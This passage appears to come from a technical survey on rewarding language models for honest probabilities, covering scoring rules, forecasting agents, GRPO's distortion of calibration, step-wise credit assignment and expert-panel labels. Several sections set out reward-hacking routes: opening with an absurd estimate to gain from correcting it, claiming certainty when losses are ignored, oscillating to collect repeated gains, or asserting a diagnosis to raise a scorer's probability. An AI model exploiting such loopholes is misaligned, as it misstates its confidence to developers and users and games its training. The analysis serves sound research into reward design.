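In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR with three models trained on mathematics. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR again improved calibration inside and outside mathematics, though the calibration error outside mathematics remained between 0.20 and 0.28. It also lowered the three models' accuracy on mathematics by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points. The proof that honest confidence does not reduce accuracy applies to a model that has fully optimised its reward, and real training can stop well short of that.

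### Five proper rules and five different forecasters

RLCR's training questions had known answers. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead used 8,041 yes/no questions about real events, which they built from news published between July 2024 and January 2026. One question, dated 3 December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. They gave the model, GPT-OSS-120B, only summaries of news from before the forecast date. Questions covered periods of 7 to 90 days, and the team discarded any without a clear resolution.

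The team used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The model wrote eight forecasts for each training question, and training made it more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored above the average of the eight. The team trained five copies of the model that differed only in the scoring rule. Besides the Brier and logarithmic rules, it tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). It also tried two "beta" rules, which let a designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

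| Reward during training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The ranking column gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

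In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's score was better than that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model's by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over the constant forecast.

The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the log-trained model, but that difference is too small to matter. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each rule, the log-trained models did slightly better even on the Brier score, averaging 0.1651 against 0.1662. They also had lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066.

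The Brier and logarithmic rewards still led to different kinds of errors across the repeated runs. The team used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), more information (response to evidence that matters) and less noise (random scatter). The Brier reward produced more information, while the logarithmic reward did better on bias and noise. A user who averages many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging reduces noise but cannot supply missing information.

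These rules all have the same ideal answer, but they don't push equally hard toward it. For any smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected penalty is

w(p) × (p − q),

where w(p) is a weight that depends on the rule. The slope is zero at p = q whatever the weight, which is why the ideal answer is the same. For the Brier score, w is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic loss it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%. Logarithmic training therefore pushes about five times as hard to correct a 5% forecast that should be 10% as to correct a 50% forecast that should be 55%. The Brier score treats the two errors alike.

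Beta(8,8) gives a 5% forecast only about a hundred-thousandth of the weight it gives a 50% forecast. With unlimited data and training, even that small weight might eventually produce the right probability. But these runs lasted only 200 training steps, and many good forecasts would have been low because most of the events didn't happen. This probably explains why Beta(8,8) produced the worst calibration of the five rules. The team ran most of the rules only once and didn't tune the training settings for each, so the table is better evidence that the choice of rule matters than of how the rules rank.

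### Scoring a forecast at several dates

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent, AlphaBet, to revise its forecasts of an event as news arrives. At each of several dates before the event resolves, the agent searches a news archive that ends on that date, reads articles, runs calculations, and assigns a probability to every possible outcome. After the event resolves, each forecast gets its own Brier score, which can range from 0 to 2.

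All these forecasts can be scored against one outcome, even when they differ. For the woman with a suspected lung clot, the best estimates at successive stages were 15%, 40%, 30% and 75%. Each has the best expected score given the evidence at that stage. But because all four scores depend on how a single scan happened to turn out, they are less informative than scores from four different patients would be.

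Ye and colleagues divide a forecasting agent's avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between the forecast supported by all the available news and the one supported by the articles the agent found. The reporting gap is the difference between the forecast those articles support and the one the agent gives.

Suppose the agent's articles support a 60% chance that a parliament will pass a bill. In half of such cases the complete news archive would support 80%, and in the other half 40%. The agent reports 50%. On the simpler yes/no scale, the information gap adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected Brier score and the reporting gap adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total equals the average squared distance between the agent's 50% and the archive's 80% or 40%, which is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05. A proper score penalises both gaps, so it rewards better searching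 as well as better judgment.

The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with 3,965 dated forecasts in all. The events came from an environment for training and testing forecasters, introduced in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It replays old news date by date and gives each event between three and ten forecast dates, favouring days when market prices moved or a lot of news appeared.

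The researchers tested the agent on 230 later Forecast-Dojo events and on 343 questions from FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| Untrained model | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
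| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

AlphaBet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model from early 2026, which scored 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.497 on FutureX with the same tools. AlphaBet still did much worse than the betting market, whose prices scored 0.498 on the Forecast-Dojo events.

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates improved the Brier score by 0.042 over training on one date. The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions were allowed the same number of training updates, but the multi-date version was trained on almost four times as many distinct combinations of question and evidence. The experiment did not include a version trained on 3,965 different events with one date each, so some of the gain may come from more varied training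 examples.

On FutureX, the multi-date version's extra gain was only 0.012, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Most of the improvement there came from training on outcomes rather than from using multiple dates. FutureX used the same news archive, tools and three-month period as the Forecast-Dojo test, so the result shows that the training carries over to questions from a new source. That is a much easier test than a new field such as medicine.

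To separate the two gaps, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found and gave them to models that could read but not search. Every model's forecasts scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained agent's articles. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version's forecasts scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. Training therefore improved reporting about four times as much as it improved searching.

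Even without any articles, the trained model scored 0.035 better than the untrained model, which scored 0.801, worse than giving every option an equal probability. A good part of what the trained model learned from outcomes may therefore have been to give less confident probabilities when it had little information.

### How dividing the rewards changes the probability

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. The model makes several forecasts on the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

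Subtracting the average is harmless because, in a group of G forecasts, it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the spread causes trouble because the spread depends on what happened.

Suppose the evidence supports 80%, and half the forecasts in a large group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event occurs, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't occur, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing by these numbers makes each occurrence count four times as much as each non-occurrence. Training then behaves as if the odds were

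(0.80/0.04) : (0.20/0.16) = 16 : 1,

which corresponds to 94% instead of 80%.

Ye and colleagues derive the general result for any number of outcomes. If outcome k has probability q_k, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the group's scores when k happens, training in large groups pushes toward

q̃_k = [q_k/(σ_k + ε)] / Σ_j[q_j/(σ_j + ε)],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The taught probability equals the real one only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

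On a yes/no question, the distortion reinforces itself. When the forecasts cluster tightly around p and ε is negligible, the odds that training teaches are the real odds multiplied by the odds of p. Once the forecasts in the example reach 94%, the target becomes 4 × 16 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. In their experiment with invented questions, Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO drove forecasts to the highest available probability when the true rate was above 50% and to the lowest when it was below.

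They found a similar problem when they trained a model on real laboratory data to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%).

With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or move them between options. In AlphaBet's experiments, it made the model overconfident. With a logarithmic reward, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.687 without the division, but worsened it to 0.779 with the division. The accuracy of the model's top answer didn't change significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could have missed the damage. The RLCR and five-rule experiments also left the division out.

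Keeping the logarithmic reward finite can cause a smaller distortion. The AlphaBet team treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when scoring the outcome that occurred. If an event's true probability were 0.05%, a model would then score better on average by reporting zero than by reporting the true probability.

### The ungraded reasoning between two probabilities

Turtel and colleagues graded only the final probability, with no separate reward for the reasoning. AlphaBet gets a score on every date, but the score applies equally to everything the agent wrote on that date, including its searches, inferences and final probabilities.

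Suppose an agent is estimating the probability of a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire by a given deadline. It trusts optimistic statements from negotiators too much, which raises its estimate, then misreads the deadline as a month too early, which lowers it. The two mistakes happen to cancel, leaving the estimate at the 5% that the evidence supports. If no ceasefire follows, the agent gets an excellent score, and training makes both mistakes more likely. Training on outcomes should gradually discourage the mistakes, since they won't always cancel over many questions, but someone reading the agent's reasoning could point out the wrong date after one forecast.

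Lee and Lee tried to bring reasoning into the reward by asking the model for a separate confidence that its reasoning was correct. Their method lowered calibration error outside mathematics to between 0.16 and 0.19 for the three models. But the label for the reasoning still came from the final answer, so when the answer was wrong, the method penalised any confidence in the reasoning, even if the reasoning was sound. This is more defensible in mathematics than in forecasting, where sound reasoning is often followed by an unlikely result.

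By asking for probabilities more often, a developer could grade more of the reasoning between them and could also score the change from one to the next. But some useful work doesn't affect the next probability. One version of AlphaBet kept a notebook of evidence and open questions from each date to the next, and it scored slightly worse than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was because the work on each date was rewarded only for that date's forecast. An agent that recorded a useful fact in December got no credit when that fact improved its forecast in January.

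## Dividing the credit for one outcome among several steps

A developer who knows how a case turned out can also grade the changes between a model's stated probabilities. This is a form of credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much of a final result each step deserves. If a model moves from p_old to p_new and the outcome is y (1 or 0), the update's credit is the improvement in the Brier score:

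gain = (p_old − y)² − (p_new − y)².

For the woman with the suspected lung clot, the three updates would earn the following.

| Finding | Update | Gain if she has a clot | Gain if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf | 15% to 40% | +0.3625 | −0.1375 |
| Hazy patch on X-ray | 40% to 30% | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Enlarged right heart | 30% to 75% | +0.4275 | −0.4725 |
| Total | 15% to 75% | +0.66 | −0.54 |

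The gains add up to the first penalty minus the last (0.7225 − 0.0625 = 0.66 if she has a clot), so they divide the whole improvement among the steps.

The X-ray row shows the weakness of this method. If she has a clot, the model loses 0.13 for reading the X-ray correctly, because the evidence happened to point the wrong way. Such bad luck averages out over many patients. When the evidence supports p_new, the new report's expected penalty comes from chance alone, and the old report's is higher by (p_old − p_new)². A justified update therefore gains the square of its size on average, which is 0.25² = 0.0625 for the swollen calf.

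Chance variation in a single patient's gain is much larger than the average gain. The calf update's two possible gains differ by 0.5, and 40% of such patients have a clot, so the standard deviation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.245. A developer would need about 62 similar patients for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero. They would need only about 15 for the large update after the heart ultrasound, but about 340 for the small one after the X-ray, the number given earlier for telling 30% from 40%. Careful reasoning often consists of small updates, which are the hardest for this method to grade.

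### Later gains can cancel the earlier reports

Training methods often credit an action with everything that follows it, because a good early move may pay off only later. For stated probabilities, this defeats the purpose of grading the steps. Let s_t be the Brier penalty for the report at step t, and s_T the penalty for the last report. If step t also gets credit for all later gains, it receives

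(s_{t−1} − s_t) + (s_t − s_{t+1}) + … + (s_{T−1} − s_T) = s_{t−1} − s_T.

The step's own penalty, s_t, no longer appears. The model made the previous report before this step began, so it can still affect only the last penalty.

Suppose the model had written 90% instead of 40% after seeing the calf, and the woman does have a clot. The first gain would rise from 0.3625 to 0.7125, and the second would fall from −0.13 to −0.48. With the later gains included, the first update would still receive 0.66. If she had no clot, the exaggeration wouldn't change the first update's credit either, provided the later reports stayed the same.

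Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. The cancellation is then incomplete, and the step's own report keeps a weight of 1 − γ, which is only 1% at γ = 0.99.

A related problem arises when a developer gives the whole sequence a single reward equal to the total gain, s_0 − s_T, because a larger penalty for the opening estimate then increases the reward. If 15% of these patients have a clot, the expected penalty is 0.1275 for an honest opening estimate of 15% and 0.85 for an absurd one of 100%. The model would earn 0.7225 more on average by starting with the absurd estimate and correcting it later. Developers can prevent this by taking the starting probability from a source the model doesn't control, such as hospital records.

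Developers can avoid the cancellation by crediting each update with its own gain alone or by scoring every report separately, as Ye and colleagues did for AlphaBet's dated forecasts. Both methods push a stated probability in the same direction because the previous report is already fixed. With either method, writing 60% instead of 40% after the calf finding improves the result by 0.20 if there is a clot and worsens it by 0.20 if there isn't.

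A step that repeats the previous probability earns a gain of zero, but under separate scoring it gets the same score as the step before. Gains therefore show a reader more clearly which steps helped. The first estimate has no earlier estimate to compare with, so it needs its own score under either method.

### Choosing a test is different from stating a probability

Neither remedy works for a decision to order a scan, because the order itself doesn't change the probability of a clot. Treating the order and its result as one step doesn't fully solve the problem, since some tests are useful mainly because they make a later test more informative.

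*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate and longer-term credit for the questions a model asks. In one puzzle, the model had to identify a disease, and some information was useless until combined with a later observation. A model whose questions earned credit for two steps learned to collect that information and did much better than one with one-step credit. Looking further ahead helped less in ordinary games of Twenty Questions.

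This suggests that a stated probability should get only its own score, while a choice should also get credit for the gains that follow. The cancellation is harmless for a choice because the developer wants to reward searches and tests that lead to a better final report.

Credit based on a choice's actual gain still depends heavily on luck. Suppose the heart ultrasound is as accurate as it was in the pooled studies. For a patient whose probability of a clot is 30%, the scan's Brier gain could range from −0.34, when it wrongly suggests a clot, to +0.37, when it correctly detects one. The average over all possible results is 0.042. A developer can remove this luck by giving the model 0.042 for ordering the scan, whatever the scan finds.

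Kriz and colleagues used the same idea with information gain, which is based on the logarithmic score. They trained a small language model to play Twenty Questions with a list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer would be for each animal. Rewarding the expected gain generally worked better than rewarding the actual gain. It helped the model identify animals, plants and countries, but not celebrities.

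The expected gain is less reliable when the list of possibilities is incomplete. In the study, a model trained with a list of 100 mammals earned almost nothing for asking "Is it a mammal?", because every animal on the list was one. It then did worse than an untrained model at identifying other animals, and worse on mammals than a model trained on 100 assorted animals. Similarly, a diagnostic system whose list left out lung clots would give no credit for a test that could reveal one.

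### Using a language model's probability of the right answer

A model may reason for pages without stating a probability. Developers can still estimate how much each step helped by giving a language model the evidence so far and measuring how likely it considers the words of the right answer. The credit for a step is

gain = log P(right answer | evidence after the step) − log P(right answer | evidence before it).

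This is the improvement in the logarithmic score. If the woman has a clot and the language model's probabilities matched those in the table, the three steps would receive 0.98, −0.29 and 0.92, which add up to log(0.75/0.15), or 1.61. The developer needs to know the right answer during training, so they can't use the method to grade an unresolved forecast.

*Information Gain Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, applies this formula to agents that search for information over several turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, identifies IGPO's main limitation: it needs a reliable estimate of success at every turn. An estimate from the model being trained also shifts as the model changes. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids that shift by calculating the gains with a frozen model, which training does not change.

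*C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to credit the steps leading to a medical diagnosis. The system reads a patient's description and searches a medical library up to three times, summarising the results after each search, and then names a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1. A later search earns credit if its documents raise the frozen model's probability of the right diagnosis more than earlier documents did. A summary earns a bonus of 0.1 if it raises that probability by at least the median of the positive gains in its batch.

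This method can give credit to useful evidence that a keyword check would miss. In one case, the correct diagnosis for a 42-year-old man with blood in his stool and a poor diet was anaemia. The system found a document about testing stool for hidden blood. A keyword check gave the document no credit because it didn't name anaemia, but long-term bleeding is a common cause of anaemia. The document's gain was 2.97, meaning the frozen model's average probability for each piece of the word "anaemia" rose about 19-fold.

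The researchers trained two small models on 8,998 simulated consultations and tested them on four sets of medical cases. Each score below is out of 100 and is the average of an exact-match score and a score that gives partial credit for related diseases.

| Training reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Final diagnosis only | 19.6 | 23.3 |
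| IGPO | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| C-MIG | 24.7 | 27.1 |

Freezing the scorer mattered more than its size or medical knowledge. When the smaller model scored its own evidence during training, C-MIG's result fell from 24.7 to 21.3. Replacing the frozen 3-billion-parameter scorer with a 32-billion-parameter medical specialist raised the result only from 24.7 to 25.2.

These results don't show that C-MIG makes a model's stated probabilities more accurate. C-MIG doesn't elicit any, so the guarantee that a proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting doesn't apply. A summary could raise the frozen model's probability of "allergic rhinitis" by presenting good evidence, or by saying that the patient probably has allergic rhinitis. The summary bonus doesn't penalize a wrong guess, although the guess may lead to a wrong final diagnosis, which loses a much larger reward.

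Miao and colleagues report some results suggesting that the bonus tracks useful evidence. Over 180 training steps, it correlated at 0.97 with the share of cases in which the searches found a document naming the right diagnosis. But both measures rose during training, and almost any two steadily improving measures would correlate strongly. Their test of adding each reward separately is more convincing. On the smaller model, the search reward raised the overall score by 3.0 points and the summary bonus by 2.5.

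Miao and colleagues also tested whether each search should receive only its own credit. On the smaller model, adding up the search gains and applying the total to the whole attempt scored 1.3 points higher than crediting each turn separately. On the larger model, the total scored 25.8 and separate credit only 2.4. They attribute the difference to small, noisy gains at each turn. The 2.4 is close to the untrained model's 2.0, which suggests that training collapsed in that run. The exact gap therefore means little, but the result still shows that separate credit can fail in practice, even though it is cleaner in theory.

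Using the total brings back the incentive to start badly, because a poor first search leaves more room for improvement. Miao and colleagues anticipated this and withheld all search credit unless the first search raised the probability of the right diagnosis. A model therefore gets no credit after a useless first search, but it can still benefit from starting with a barely useful one.

### Rewarding rises and ignoring falls

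C-MIG also replaces negative search gains with zero. This may encourage useful searches without punishing an occasional dead end, but it can also reward a model for finishing with a high probability on the wrong answer. In the example of the woman with the suspected clot, the model finishes with a 75% probability that she has one. Replacing negative gains with zero would change the total from 0.66 to 0.79 if she does have a clot, and from −0.54 to +0.07 if she doesn't.

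Ignoring losses also removes the incentive to state honest probabilities. When the evidence after the calf supports 40%, an honest update from 15% has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.3625 = 0.145. Jumping to 100% has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.7225 = 0.289. The model's best strategy is to claim certainty, because it gains more if there is a clot and loses nothing if there isn't.

A model could also earn the same gain repeatedly. If the woman has a clot, raising the estimate from 30% to 75% earns 0.4275. Lowering it back to 30% brings no penalty, and raising it to 75% again earns another 0.4275. If losses were counted, the drop would cancel the first gain.

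Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prevented these repeated payments. They wanted to shorten a model's mathematical reasoning without removing useful steps, so they measured the log probability of the correct answer after each chunk of text. A step earned credit only if it raised that number above its highest previous value:

gain_k = max(0, ℓ_k − max_{j<k} ℓ_j).

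Here ℓ_k is the log probability after step k. If the probability rises from 15% to 90% and then falls to 30%, the model receives a reward of log(0.90/0.15) = 1.79 for the rise and no penalty for the fall, although its net improvement is only log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. A second rise to 90% would add no reward.

Li and colleagues reduced the harm by using these gains only for solutions with the right final answer. When a correct solution was too long, a step that lowered the probability also received a larger share of the length penalty. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method shortened reasoning by 64% and raised average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. A fall in the probability of the right answer in mathematics may just mean that the model explored an approach that failed. But lowering the probability of a diagnosis after contrary evidence is often the correct judgment, and a model can't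 learn to do this from a reward that ignores falls.

Rewarding only increases in probability has helped models learn to choose questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions with a reward for winning and a smaller reward for questions that raised the model's own probability of the secret word. Their larger model, with 4 billion parameters, won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a version trained without the question rewards. The method also helped on new tasks, including solving a murder mystery and finding the cause of a customer's problem.

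In the paper's tests, ignoring negative gains led to better training than including them. Large losses could swamp the reward for winning and make training unstable. A weight of 0.1 on the question rewards worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above. These results don't show that the method is safe for stated probabilities, because the model was choosing questions and couldn't increase its reward by writing down "100%".

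### Rewarding movement in a belief

Some rewards depend only on how far a belief moves, so the developer doesn't need to know the outcome. This seems sensible if evidence is useful when it changes somebody's mind, but the same evidence may earn a larger total reward when it arrives in small pieces.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, tested four such rewards on a simple problem. An agent doesn't know the results of four fair coin flips, so it starts with 16 equally likely possibilities. It can either learn all four results at once or learn only three, one at a time. Learning all four is more informative. In the formulas below, q is the probability of a possibility before an update and p is its probability afterward.

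| Reward for each update | Formula | All four at once | Three, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Σ p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared (Brier) movement | Σ(p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | Σ(√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | Σ\|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |

Hellinger and absolute movement give the higher reward to the less informative choice. Modest discounting of later rewards doesn't fix this, since Viteri and colleagues found the same preference whenever the discount factor was at least 0.9.

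A yes/no question shows why the formulas differ. Suppose the probability of "yes" starts at 50% and one piece of evidence reveals the answer. The squared movement in this probability alone is 0.5² = 0.25, and the absolute movement is 0.5. Now suppose the evidence arrives in two parts. The first moves the probability to 75% or 25%, and the second reveals the answer. The average squared movement is 0.0625 for the first part and 0.1875 for the second, which still adds up to 0.25. The average absolute movement rises to 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.

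Squared movements can be added across updates because a justified probability has no predictable direction of change. If a forecaster at 50% expected to be at 60% tomorrow on average, the forecast should already be 60%. The squared movements of two updates therefore sum, on average, to the squared distance from start to finish. The average squared movement of a justified update also equals its average Brier gain, as with the 0.0625 for the swollen calf.

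Splitting evidence also inflates a reward that counts only positive Brier gains. In the same yes/no example, revealing the truth at once earns 0.25, but revealing it in two parts earns about 0.33 on average. When the first part points the wrong way, the reward leaves out the loss but counts the recovery as a gain.

Rewards for reducing uncertainty also add up across steps, as *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves for ideal updates. Its method samples a model's answers, groups them by meaning, and rewards searches that make the answers less evenly spread across the groups, with a separate check for correctness. But useful evidence can leave a person less certain. For the woman with the suspected clot, uncertainty rises from 0.61 bits when the probability of a clot is 15% to 0.81 bits when it is 75%, so a reward based only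 on uncertainty would penalise the three findings overall. Such findings reduce uncertainty only on average over many patients.

Whether an estimate rises or falls also matters in practice. *AgentOPSD* (2026) credits each of an agent's turns with how much it changes an estimate of whether the agent will succeed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full method had a success rate of more than 85.9%. Using only the size of the change, without its sign, lowered the rate to 80.5%.

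The guarantees for information gain and squared movement assume that the beliefs are real posterior probabilities. A model that reports its own probabilities could go from 0% to 100% and back without any new evidence, and each swing would earn the maximum squared movement. Brier gains measured against the outcome don't have this problem as long as losses count too, because the gains and losses cancel whenever the belief returns to its starting point. Movement rewards are therefore safer when a separate program calculates the probabilities, as in a game with known rules, than when the model reports them.

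## Using a panel of experts and its disagreements as the label

A panel of doctors can grade a small update from one patient's file without waiting for a scan, whereas grading it by its outcome can take hundreds of similar patients. Medical educators have used panels this way for more than two decades, in an exam called the script concordance test. The name comes from a theory that doctors interpret each new finding using "scripts", organised knowledge that links an illness to its typical signs and treatments.

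*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write these tests. Each case opens with a vignette of a few sentences about a patient whose problem has more than one reasonable answer. A question then names a hypothesis the student might be considering and adds one new finding. The student marks how the finding changes the hypothesis on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no change. For the woman with the suspected lung clot, a question might ask how the swollen calf affects the hypothesis of a clot. The student's answer is a rough estimate of the finding's likelihood ratio.

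Nobody writes an answer key. Instead, 10 to 20 experienced doctors take the test individually, and their votes set the credit for each answer:

credit = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer.

Suppose ten doctors answer the question about the calf. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
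| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

A student's score is the average credit, written as a percentage, so a score of 68% doesn't mean that 68% of the answers were right.

Fournier and colleagues recommend keeping some questions that split the experts, although writers of multiple-choice exams usually treat such questions as bad. They recommend this because these questions distinguish experienced examinees from inexperienced ones better than questions on which every expert agrees, but questions with very wide splits add only noise.

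### Credit for the popular answer or for the whole spread

This test cannot show whether a model can predict how the ten doctors would split. Always answering +1 earns full credit, while matching the doctors' spread, by choosing +1 six times in ten, +2 three times and 0 once, earns an average of only 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77. Letting the model divide its answer into percentages wouldn't help if each part earned credit in proportion, because putting 100% on +1 would still score highest. Training on this credit would teach a model to give the most common answer, whether six doctors chose it or all ten did.

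To learn about the spread, a developer can ask the model for a probability for each of the five answers, then apply a proper scoring rule to each doctor's answer in turn. Some schemes score people by how well they predict one another's answers, but here the doctors only answer and the model only predicts. With the Brier score summed over all five options, the average over the panel is

Σ(p_k − f_k)² + 1 − Σf_k²,

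where p_k is the model's probability for answer k and f_k is the share of doctors who gave it. Only the first part depends on the model, and it is zero when the model states the panel's actual shares.

| Model's stated probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% on +1, 30% on +2, 10% on 0 | 0.54 |
| 100% on +1 | 0.80 |
| 20% on each of the five answers | 0.80 |

Certainty about the majority answer now scores no better than total ignorance. The logarithmic loss also works. Its average over the doctors is −Σf_k log p_k, which is already a standard penalty for training models on "soft" labels, which give each answer a share instead of naming a single answer.

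The Brier score ignores the order of the answers, so probability wrongly placed on −2 is penalized as much as probability wrongly placed on 0. The ranked probability score, another proper rule, corrects this by comparing the predicted and actual shares at or below each point on the scale. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of the profession's views. If 60% of all doctors would choose +1, the share in a random panel of ten would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out over many questions, as luck does when the label is an outcome.

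The share of doctors who answer yes is not the probability of a clot, however. Suppose ten doctors each think a clot is 60% likely, and the question asks only whether a clot is more likely than not. All ten answer yes. A model trained on the votes would learn to predict 100%, although every doctor sees a 40% chance that there is no clot. A developer who wants to use the posterior probability as the label should ask each doctor for a probability and average the answers.

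### How closely language models match the doctors

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 script concordance questions from 10 datasets and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (the senior doctors who supervise them). According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

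Models tuned for reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom rated a finding as making no difference. ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that the models tended to invent reasons why irrelevant facts mattered, while experienced doctors quickly set such facts aside. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o, although it usually does better on medical tests.

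Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions from real emergency-room notes. Each of its 194 cases lists three to five possible diagnoses and adds evidence in stages. At each stage, the model assesses how the new evidence affects those diagnoses. Fournier and colleagues advise against linking questions this way, because one misunderstanding can then spoil several answers. That rule makes sense for an exam, but the links are useful for grading a chain of reasoning, since a developer wants to see how a model handles the third finding after it has interpreted the first two.

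Two emergency physicians scored every step independently and gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. A third physician decided the rest, nearly half of the final labels. The benchmark treats each final label as the single correct answer. A model trained to state distributions could have learned from the original split instead, but two votes per question would give only a very crude distribution.

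Mehandru and colleagues scored the models' updates with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, so these scores aren't comparable with the 52.6%. The final rankings of the diagnoses allow a fairer comparison with the physicians. The two physicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.77, while the models' rankings correlated with the agreed answers at 0.44 to 0.63.

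Extra reasoning did not help here either. GPT-5.2 did about as well with its reasoning mode as without it, and Claude's rankings got worse with its reasoning mode on. When the researchers showed the models a physician's explanation of each new finding, agreement on the updates rose to between 0.72 and 0.81. But some explanations practically gave the answer away, such as one in which the physician called a lung clot "the least likely diagnosis".

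*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on judging how urgently a person needs care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Five emergency physicians, drawn from a group of 20, rated each case that needed a new label. The researchers set aside 217 cases with substantial disagreement and kept every rating for each.

The researchers asked each of 12 models the same question five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread among the physicians. No model matched closely, and the models' answers generally varied less. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the physicians' answer in 85.3% of clear cases, the best result for direct questions, so even a model that does well on clear cases can understate disagreement on hard ones. But repeating a question measures how much a model's own answers vary, which may differ from how well it can predict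 disagreement among physicians. A model that always answers "see a doctor within two days" might still predict correctly that two physicians in five would choose the emergency department. Asking models directly for the distribution of physicians' answers would test this ability.

### Why experts disagree

Experts on a panel may disagree because someone made a mistake, the question was badly worded, the patient's file was missing information, or they have different priorities. If a developer treats all these disagreements the same way in training, the model will learn to reproduce mistakes along with real uncertainty.

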